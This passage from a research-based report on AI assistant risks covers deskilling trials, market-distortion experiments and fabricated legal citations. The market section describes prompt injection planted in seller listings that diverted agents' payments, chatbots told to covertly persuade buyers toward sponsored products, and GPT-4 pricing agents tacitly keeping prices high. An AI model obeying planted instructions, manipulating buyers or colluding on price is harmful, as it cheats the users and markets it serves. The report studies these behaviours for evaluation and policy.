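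The evidence on upskilling inhibition is stronger because it includes randomised trials of conversational assistants. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) reports the largest well-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023.

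The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without any help. The exam questions closely resembled the practice problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period:

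- textbooks and notes only;
- "GPT Base", a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4;
- "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but had the correct solutions and common student mistakes in its instructions, and gave hints instead of answers.

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than with textbooks, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. In the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The GPT Tutor students scored about the same as the textbook group, so the safeguards prevented the loss but didn't produce a gain.

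Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that GPT-4's errors misled the students, although it answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time. Students didn't do clearly worse on exam questions that matched problems the model often got wrong than on those that matched problems it seldom got wrong. The most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer, which supports the researchers' view that students were using it as a crutch. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but if the crutch explanation is right, greater accuracy won't fix the problem and might encourage more copying.

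Students with GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers. They asked them to complete two tasks using Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. Half had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. All participants had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without AI.

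The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz and was not significantly faster. Some participants spent over 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, described them as mostly junior engineers in its summary. Upskilling inhibition can therefore affect people well into their careers when they have to learn something new.

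The two 17% losses differ in size when divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. The loss is about 0.2 standard deviations for the Turkish students and 0.74 for the programmers. But with only 52 programmers, the plausible range for the second figure is about 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effects could be similar.

Both trials tested people soon after practice, so the results don't show whether the gap would persist for a year, or whether the AI users would catch up once they had to work alone.

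### Trials in which AI helped learners

Other trials have found that AI improves learning. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor in Schools Can Improve Learning Outcomes* (2024), some students in four high-school classes learning English had interactive GPT-4 sessions instead of ordinary homework, and they learned more than the other students. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* lists four more recent randomised trials of tutoring platforms and reports gains in learning and efficiency.

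These results are compatible with those of Bastani and colleagues. The products were mostly built to teach, like GPT Tutor, and some were compared with no help at all, which is easier to beat than a textbook and notes. Microsoft's evidence review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), similarly concludes that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT can damage critical thinking when students use them without scaffolding, meaning structured support that keeps the student doing the work.

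Some evidence from colonoscopy training is encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with a detector later performed better on their own than those who had trained without one. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

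Work from 2026 has mostly added to the worries about general-purpose tools. FutureEd, an education think tank, reported on *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June working paper about mathematics students. Rismanchian, one of the researchers on the paper, fears that "cognitive surrender" extends to writing and science. Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish school trial, has since run an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students. He told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI to generate lesson materials with little input of their own, and that the results are not good enough. If so, teachers' use of AI could reduce how much students learn, even if the students never use it themselves.

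### What surveys and brain measurements can't show

Much of the public debate rests on weaker evidence. In a 2025 survey by Gerlich, people who used AI more often had worse critical thinking. In another, by Lee and colleagues, knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin point out that such surveys may not capture cause and effect. People who dislike hard thinking may turn to AI more often.

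Self-reports can also be wrong. In the Turkish trial, the students who learned less didn't know it, so a survey of them would have found no problem. People who have read about deskilling might also report a loss of skill that hasn't happened, because they assume it has affected them.

Brain-measurement studies such as MIT's *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) address a different question. Lower brain activity while someone uses an assistant suggests they are putting less effort into the task, as would presumably be true of someone using a calculator. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to take the assistant away and measure how well the person performs. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke likens the MIT study's design to Shen and Tamkin's, and complains that people treat each new paper of this kind as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. Shen and Tamkin's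 quiz supports a narrower claim, that people who used AI for a new task learned less about it on average.

### Is it bad to lose an obsolete skill?

People have given up many skills to machines without much regret. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer to call the change in colonoscopy "skill reallocation". They argue that a doctor who spends less effort spotting polyps can spend more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each polyp. They compare this change to calculators and autopilot, and say it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

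Jason Dominitz, who led a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, compared polyp detectors to blind-spot indicators in cars. In *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, he told GI & Hepatology News that drivers may come to depend on the indicators, but raised the possibility that the technology prevents accidents in the first place. Detection rose by 4.2 percentage points at hospitals that received detectors and fell slightly at the others. The study did not test how well the doctors could do unaided.

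Suppose a detector raises detection by 4.2 points when it is on, as in the American hospitals, and deskilling lowers it by 6 points when the detector is off, as in the Polish clinics. Patients as a group then benefit if the detector is on for more than about 59% of examinations. The two figures come from very different patients, so the threshold is only illustrative. But a hospital that uses its detector almost every time could accept some deskilling and still find more adenomas.

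The main reply is that someone has to notice when the AI is wrong, which takes the skill the AI has replaced. In colonoscopy, for example, the detectors in Dominitz's study did not make doctors better at finding sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited evidence that doctors move their eyes less when a detector is on, and inferred that they wait for its marks instead of searching. A doctor who does this will tend to miss whatever the detector misses.

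The analogies also support the reply more than they first seem to. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so its users have little to check. But autopilot sometimes fails, and Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to minimise their use of it to keep their manual skills.

Whether a skill is obsolete therefore depends on how often the AI fails, whether anything else would catch the failure, and whether catching it requires the old skill. With this in mind, Shen and Tamkin left questions on writing code out of their quiz, since a programmer can easily fix a syntax error by asking an AI. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which a person needs to check an AI's work. The largest gap between the groups was in debugging, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. It would be hard to dismiss that skill as obsolete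 while people remain responsible for the code.

Direct evidence about oversight is still limited, because neither learning trial planted errors for participants to catch. Lawyers who file citations invented by an AI have failed to check its output, but that doesn't show that they had lost the ability to check it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, worry that human review of AI-produced research could become obsolete. This is a forecast, but the outcome would be more troubling than the loss of a single technique, because there might be nobody left who could tell whether the AI deserved trust.

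### Deskilling as a structural problem

Ferdman (2025) argues that deskilling is a structural problem. If so, telling people to use AI more carefully will not be enough, because they often don't control how they use it. The Polish doctors did not choose which days the detector was on. A trainee can't practise on cases that the hospital has given to software, and a programmer who writes everything by hand may miss deadlines that the employer set with AI in mind.

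Loss of skill can harm organisations as well as individuals. Natali and colleagues warn that an organisation becomes fragile when it relies on AI and its staff have forgotten how to work without it. Individual doctors have little reason to take this risk into account, and neither do the companies that sell the software. Chalkidis and Søgaard think developers should encourage users to disengage from their assistants at times. They call for regulation because they see no economic incentive for developers to do this.

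The structural view is persuasive about who can fix the problem, but it can understate how much individual habits matter. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's AI group learned very different amounts, even though they all had the same assistant, tasks and time limit.

### Uses that preserved skill

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How participants used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
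|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Delegated the whole task | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more as they went on | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

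The people who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. People still learned when the AI wrote the code, provided they then worked to understand it. Relying on the AI to fix errors was the slowest approach and the worst for learning, perhaps because people without AI learned the library by resolving errors.

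These comparisons are only suggestive because the AI group had just 26 people, about four per pattern, and they chose their own approach. Someone curious enough to ask follow-up questions might have scored well anyway. The Turkish trial is better evidence because researchers randomly chose which classes got the version that withheld answers. It also shows that developers can build the safeguard into the product rather than rely on students' self-discipline.

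For people who already have a skill, the usual proposal is regular practice with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this for colonoscopy, and want hospitals to track each doctor's performance both with and without AI. Tracking would be valuable even if deskilling turns out to be rare, since doctors may not notice their own decline. Practice sessions may not be enough, though, because the doctors in the Polish study were already working without the detector on many days, and their unaided detection rate still fell.

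## Market distortion: experiments with assistants that shop and trade

Market distortion, one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's eight risks, can harm even people who have never used an assistant. It can happen in four ways:

- an assistant has a consistent bias, such as taking whichever offer arrives first;
- its maker or an advertiser steers the choice;
- sellers' assistants keep prices high together, though nobody told them to;
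- a few firms control which assistants can enter a shop, or which shops an assistant's users get to see.

Most of the evidence for biased choice and price coordination comes from simulations. Researchers have tested steering on real people, and a lawsuit has raised the question of access.

### Microsoft's simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a market in which AI agents both buy and sell. A customer's agent receives a request, such as one for a restaurant that serves crispy flautas and has outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory, messages the restaurants' agents about prices and amenities, receives offers and pays for one. In another version, the customers hire contractors. The larger market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

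The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, measured how much each customer gained from a purchase with the formula

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is what the customer would pay to have the request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase includes every requested item and amenity and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. Consumer welfare is the sum of *U* over all completed purchases. This measure gives no credit for a partial match, so a diner who wanted live music and pays $12 for the right meal at a restaurant without it scores −12. Missing an amenity therefore lowers welfare much more than overpaying does.

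The agents shopped fairly well, but results varied a lot between models. Even when they had to search for themselves, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google beat a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored amenities.

| Model | As a buyer | Against false claims and planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Close to the best possible welfare when given the three best matches | Mostly resistant |
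| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Also close to the best possible; contacted every business it found | Mostly resistant, but weaker against the strongest planted instructions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Beat the cheapest-item rule; in some tests always took the first offer | Almost completely resistant |
| GPT-4o | Beat the cheapest-item rule; in some tests always took the first offer | Vulnerable |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market | Very vulnerable |
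| Qwen3-14b | Often stopped before paying, or bought without any criteria | Made too few purchases to judge |

The false claims included invented awards, fake reviews and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The planted instructions were text in a business's description, disguised as a system command to choose that business. With the vulnerable models, these instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

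Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better than this result suggests.

The most striking result was that agents strongly favored the first offer to arrive. They accepted it between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. That overstates the advantage for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

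These percentages measure how often agents accepted the first offer, not how much they lost by doing so. If the offers were as alike as the businesses the researchers used to test search order, an agent lost nothing by accepting the first. The loss depends on how often a better offer arrives later. Bansal and colleagues suspect that poor early offers partly explain why welfare fell with longer search results, but they did not isolate that effect.

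### How the worse seller can win

Suppose a meal is worth $24 to a diner and costs a restaurant $6 to make. Restaurant A replies instantly and charges $14. Restaurant B replies a minute later and charges $10 for the same meal. An assistant that waited for both offers would choose B, and the diner would get a meal worth $14 more to them than its price.

If assistants take the first offer 90% of the time, the average diner gains 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $14 = $10.40, which is $3.60 less than the possible $14. Restaurant A earns $7.20 per diner and B earns 40 cents, although B is the better seller.

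| What restaurant B does | Share of diners | Profit per diner in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price at $10 | 10% | $0.40 |
| Cuts its price to $8 | 10% | $0.20 |
| Keeps its price, but replies first half the time | 50% | $2.00 |

A price cut, which would normally win customers, halves restaurant B's profit because most assistants never compare the offers. Replying faster multiplies B's profit by five. Both restaurants would therefore gain more from spending on speed than on food, and A has little reason to lower its price.

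The example assumes that the 90% stays the same whatever the price gap, but an assistant might well wait if the first price was much too high. The bias also looks easy to fix, since a developer could require the assistant to collect several offers before paying.

### Position, labels and ratings

In most online shops an assistant sees a page of products all at once, so layout matters more than the order in which products arrive. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models choose from pages in a mock shop. They randomised the products' positions and labels to measure the effect of each separately.

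The first three rows below show how often an agent would choose a product that it otherwise chose 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that a move from the second row to the first would offset | About 100% | About 100% | About 17% |

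All three models sensibly preferred cheaper, better-rated products and were less likely to choose sponsored ones. But they also favoured certain positions on the page, and a seller who could double the price after moving up one row would be profiting from the layout. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce this bias. It also persisted when they read a plain text list, although GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini the third.

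Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude was the shopper, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the most successful one added 23.6 points.

They also found that agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products, and that an update to the model could change products' market shares. A seller might lose half its customers overnight without changing its product or price. This fits the definition of market distortion better than the position effect does, because human shoppers also favour the top of a page. Allouah and colleagues did not test people on the same pages, so we can't tell from their results whether agents are more biased than the shoppers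 they would replace. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* also found that agents were "strongly biased choosers" in a realistic web shop.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested in both main experiments. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, a product's position affected their choices, but in Bansal and colleagues' directory they chose almost evenly among identical businesses. This is probably because agents in the directory could question the businesses before buying, so the order of replies mattered more than the order of the list. A bias measured in one kind of shop may therefore not carry over to another.

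### Tests on newer models

All these models are old by late 2026, and nobody seems to have rerun the first-offer test on current ones. Related experiments suggest that order still matters. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the effect of a marketing cue by the price premium it can offset, and reports a strong bias towards whatever comes first. A large premium does not necessarily mean that a cue has a strong effect, because almost any cue can offset a large premium if the model gives little weight to price.

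In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), models posted offers to buy and sell. The first offer influenced the opening offers of agents on the other side of the market, even though nothing required them to respond to it.

*PrefBench* (2026) tested newer models as sellers. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus each settled in the first round in at least 7,408 of 7,500 negotiations, despite an instruction not to aim only for immediate acceptance. They earned far less than a simple rule-based seller that conceded gradually. The haste is similar, but here it presumably benefits the buyer.

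Researchers now check for first-offer bias before treating a model's choices as evidence of what it prefers. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, requires models to pass this check.

### Sponsored recommendations

Steering is a different problem because somebody gains from it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues' *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026) tested 23 models, and that most recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when an instruction nudged them towards it.

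*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow such advice. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, having secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

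| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

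The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The difference between 61.2% and 55.5% was not statistically significant, so there is little sign that the labels protected people, which is a serious problem for any rule that relies on disclosure.

The large increase in sponsored book sales came from telling the model to persuade, not from conversation alone. The neutral chatbot sold only slightly more sponsored books than the search page, and that difference wasn't significant.

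Participants who had been talked into a sponsored book kept it instead of taking a dollar about as often as other participants kept theirs. Telling them about the sponsorship lowered the share who kept their book by about five percentage points. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average, and most of the harm would have fallen on writers whose books weren't sponsored. In a real shop, sponsored products are not chosen at random. Sellers with high profit margins can afford to pay more for recommendations, so buyers might lose more, as they would with Wu and colleagues' flights.

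An assistant can also steer a choice before it recommends anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated an assistant that asked the buyer one question and passed the answer to a separate program, which chose between two products. When Li told the assistant to ask about the sponsored product's advantage but not its rival's, the program picked the sponsored product 30 percentage points more often, and the simulated buyer was worse off. The program never learned who the sponsor was, so an inspector who examined only the final ranking would have found nothing wrong. Li tested one recommending model on simulated buyers and warns that the results do not establish effects on real buyers.

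Users can defend themselves against at least crude steering by adding a short request. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and tried four such requests. The most effective cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on the open-source models and to zero on OpenAI's. But people have to suspect steering before they use this defence, and most of Salvi and colleagues' participants didn't.

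### Advertising in real assistants

Companies already sell ads in AI assistants. Google extended ads to AI Overviews, its search engine's AI-written answers, on desktop in May 2025. *Just Ask for a Table* notes that OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), Google selects ads using both the user's question and the generated answer, while Microsoft uses signals from the conversation. US Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors.

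None of this shows that a company has told its assistant to argue for a sponsor, the instruction that made the difference in the book experiment. An ad beside an honest answer is closer to what search engines have sold for decades. The concern is that a company already earning money from the conversation has a reason to go further, and outsiders can't easily see its instructions to the model.

*From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) matched volunteers' everyday conversations with assistants to their later browsing and searches, and found some evidence that assistants can move people towards brands they had not previously engaged with. The study was observational, so some volunteers may have been about to look at those brands anyway. Such influence is also not necessarily distortion, since a good recommendation would have the same effect.

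### Sellers' assistants that keep prices high

Competition authorities have worried for years that pricing software might learn to avoid competing. The danger seemed remote because older programs needed long and expensive training to do this. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed that a language model can start doing this almost immediately.

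Two simulated firms sold similar products, and a separate copy of GPT-4 set each firm's price over 300 rounds. Each copy received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating. It could not send messages to the other copy and was not told that its competitor was a program.

If each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price in this market is 1.47, at which neither firm would gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for the GPT-4 agents, either of which a shopkeeper could easily write without meaning any harm. One repeated that profit was the priority, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more units. The agents settled above the competitive price under both sets, earning close to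 monopoly profits with the first and charging about 1.69 on average with the second.

In February 2026 they repeated the test with the profit-focused instructions and GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was still above the competitive level, at 1.79, or 22% higher.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues read the plans that the GPT-4 agents wrote for themselves between rounds. Some mentioned avoiding a price war. The researchers then rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a single sentence. The agent's next price was higher if the sentence was about avoiding a price war, and lower if it was about undercutting the competitor. This is good evidence that the written plans affected the prices.

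The evidence that the agents punished each other for price cuts is weaker. Under the profit-focused instructions, an agent followed a competitor's cut of 10 cents with a cut of only about 1 cent in the next round. That seems too small to deter undercutting, so the agents may have kept prices high mostly out of caution. Buyers pay the same either way, but if caution is the reason, a court would have even less evidence of an agreement between the firms.

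Another result suggests that competition could partly correct the problem. When one firm used the profit-focused instructions and the other used those that mentioned lower prices, the second firm earned more, so each firm has some reason to switch to the second set. Switching would reduce the overcharge but not eliminate it, because prices stayed above the competitive level even when both firms used the second set.

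Real markets have more sellers, new entrants and customers who change their habits. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and others, which found that firms that adopted AI pricing then raised their markups faster. Coordination could explain this, but so could software that is better at working out what each customer will pay. Fish and colleagues also report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, though this doesn't show that the airlines' prices are collusive.

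### What simulations can't show

A simulation can show that a particular model has a bias that could damage a market, but not how much shoppers are losing, because the simulated losses depend on numbers the researchers chose. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates shopping platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit assistants' preference for certain positions. Position can change a product's appeal by 1.30 points, and price and quality together by only about 0.15. With those values, position inevitably outweighs price and quality. In Allouah and colleagues' estimates, by contrast, doubling a product's price lowers its appeal to Claude Sonnet 4 by about 1.1 points on a similar scale. Affonso's assumption is reasonable only for nearly identical products.

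Simulated markets also leave out much of what keeps real sellers honest. The agents in *Magentic Marketplace* did not learn from earlier purchases, so a restaurant that overcharged did not lose repeat business. The market had no reviews or refunds, and no human customer to check the bill and complain. Some of these omissions make the results too pessimistic, but others may make them too optimistic, since real sellers would have months to discover what works on a popular assistant. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to agents' mistakes rather than to conflicting incentives, so their results don't show what an assistant would do if its maker earned a commission.

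### Amazon, Perplexity and control of access

Even an unbiased assistant is of little use if shops can block it. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can buy things on Amazon for its user. Amazon's public dispute with Perplexity began in November 2025, according to Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026). PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026) reported that a court temporarily barred the tool from Amazon's site in March 2026.

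The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reported that the court held Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. The court reasoned that the user, rather than the tool, accesses the site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quoted the judges as adding that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

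Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity concerned a temporary ban on Perplexity's AI shopping agent. Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) pointed out that the lawsuit was still going in August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, went further than the ruling by concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents.

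The ruling makes it harder for a dominant shop to insist that customers use its own assistant. But it doesn't prevent the assistants from becoming gatekeepers themselves. If most people shopped through two or three of them, a small seller that now depends on its ranking on Amazon would depend on its ranking in those assistants instead.

### The case that assistants strengthen buyers

Shopping around takes time, and sellers profit from customers who don't bother. An assistant can compare a hundred offers with almost no effort, read the small print and ask questions that a person would have to phone about. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper described in MIT IDE's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, theorises that AI agents will reduce transaction costs almost to zero. The title refers to Ronald Coase, the economist who argued that these costs explain much of how businesses organise themselves.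 If such costs disappeared, sellers would have to compete harder on price and quality.

The simulations give this argument some support. When they had good search results, Bansal and colleagues' better agents came close to the best possible outcome by asking sellers for information that wasn't listed. Allouah and colleagues' agents responded to price about as strongly as human shoppers do. A moderately biased assistant could still leave someone better off than if they had bought from the first shop they thought of.

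*The Coasean Singularity?* also argues that much depends on who owns the agent. An agent supplied by the retailer is convenient, but the retailer has a reason to design it for its own benefit, while a "bring-your-own" agent works for the buyer. This distinction is useful but too simple for an assistant funded by advertising, because the user brings the agent to the shop but advertisers pay for it.

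The two sides make different predictions, so evidence from real shops could decide between them. Researchers could randomly assign shoppers to use an independent assistant, a retailer's assistant or none, then compare what they paid and whether they were still happy with the purchase a month later. If the search-cost argument is right, shoppers with assistants should pay less for goods of equal quality, and sellers' margins should shrink as more customers use assistants. If distortion is the larger effect, sales should move towards sellers that reply fastest, rank highest or pay commission, even when their products are no better or cheaper.

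The trial would also need to cover whole markets or towns. If assistants push up prices for everyone, shoppers without one will pay more too, so a comparison between individuals in the same market would not show the increase.

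## Professional standards: false citations in court and advice without a licence

The Ada Lovelace Institute's worry about professional standards combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- professionals who use assistants may do worse work than their profession requires;
- assistants may do professional work themselves, without the licence, insurance or duties that bind people;
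- the standard may shift, so that competent work comes to mean something different.

The institute's heading would cover a solicitor who files invented cases, a chatbot that advises a tenant directly and a court that rewrites its rules on checking, but these have little else in common.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

Lawyers' mistakes with AI are unusually well documented because opponents and judges look up the cases that lawyers cite. The best-known English judgment on such mistakes, the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), deals with two cases.

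Frederick Ayinde challenged Haringey council for not housing him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. One had the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that a council must provide accommodation during such a review, although the Housing Act only permits it to.

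The council's solicitor couldn't find the cases and wrote to Haringey Law Centre, the charity representing Ayinde, on 4 February 2025. The law centre asked the barrister for copies several times but received none. A month later it sent the council a reply the barrister had drafted, which described the problem as "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain it. The council then applied for its wasted costs. In April a judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, though he said he could not determine whether she had used AI.

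She denied using AI to prepare the documents, and later said she might have picked up AI-written summaries from internet searches without realising what they were. According to the High Court, either she had included fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Both would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The court decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was junior and partly because of open questions about her training and supervision. Her chambers disputed her claim that it had supervised her poorly.

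In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He did his own legal research, using public AI tools among other sources, and his solicitor relied on it in a witness statement without checking it. This time the court found the problem, when a judicial assistant checked 45 citations. Eighteen of the cases did not exist, and many of the others lacked the quotations attributed to them or did not support the argument. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who was considering the application.

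### What the court told lawyers to do

The court applied duties that already existed. A lawyer who uses AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments, before advising a client or addressing a court. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's research, as it would if a trainee had done it. Haringey Law Centre had never routinely checked its barristers' citations, and its chief executive has since told staff to check all of them.

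A tax tribunal had suggested that people could reduce the danger by asking a chatbot not to answer when it was unsure. The High Court did not think this would materially reduce the risk, because the critical safeguard is to look the case up. That seems right even for much better models, since looking up a citation takes a minute or two and settles whether the case exists.

The court's message to managers was newer. Professional bodies had published warnings about AI since 2023, and the court concluded that guidance alone was not enough. It said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply, and that judges would ask in later cases whether they had. It added that public criticism alone would seldom be a sufficient penalty. The Bar Council, the barristers' professional body, commented in *AI in law* that some of the profession seemed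 to treat AI as a special category that didn't need the usual care.

The court referred the barrister and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators. The Solicitors Regulation Authority received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*. The article's subject is Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer who used AI-generated quotes and citations when defending himself in a disciplinary case. Legal Futures' *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* reported that this was the tribunal's first case involving AI hallucinations (material made up by an AI). Kumar also had a conviction for employing someone whose immigration status barred them from the job, but the tribunal said it would have struck him off for either offence alone.

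The problem has continued since the judgment. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* quotes a November 2026 Guardian story reporting that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case (guestposter, 2026). The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer produced during an internet search. If so, lawyers at a firm that bans chatbots could still pick up an invented case from an ordinary search page.

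### Why 2,334 cases is not a rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the main international record of these incidents. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put his count at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. As he explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, he includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, with some exceptions. The record therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed or that the judge ignored. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

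The quarterly number of cases has been falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools.

Some of the fall may disappear as cases discovered late are added to the database. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, the database now includes roughly 1,630 cases decided by that day, so well over a hundred were added later.

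Turning the count into a rate requires knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The count fell by 14% between the second and third quarters. If the number of AI-assisted filings grew by half in that time, the rate would have fallen by about 42%. But if judges have become less likely to remark on a fake citation, the true rate may not have fallen at all.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between groups. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, took 114 American cases involving lawyers from the database and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may be more careless, since they have fewer people to check a brief, but she also describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would account for many of the cases even if they were no more careless than large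 firms.

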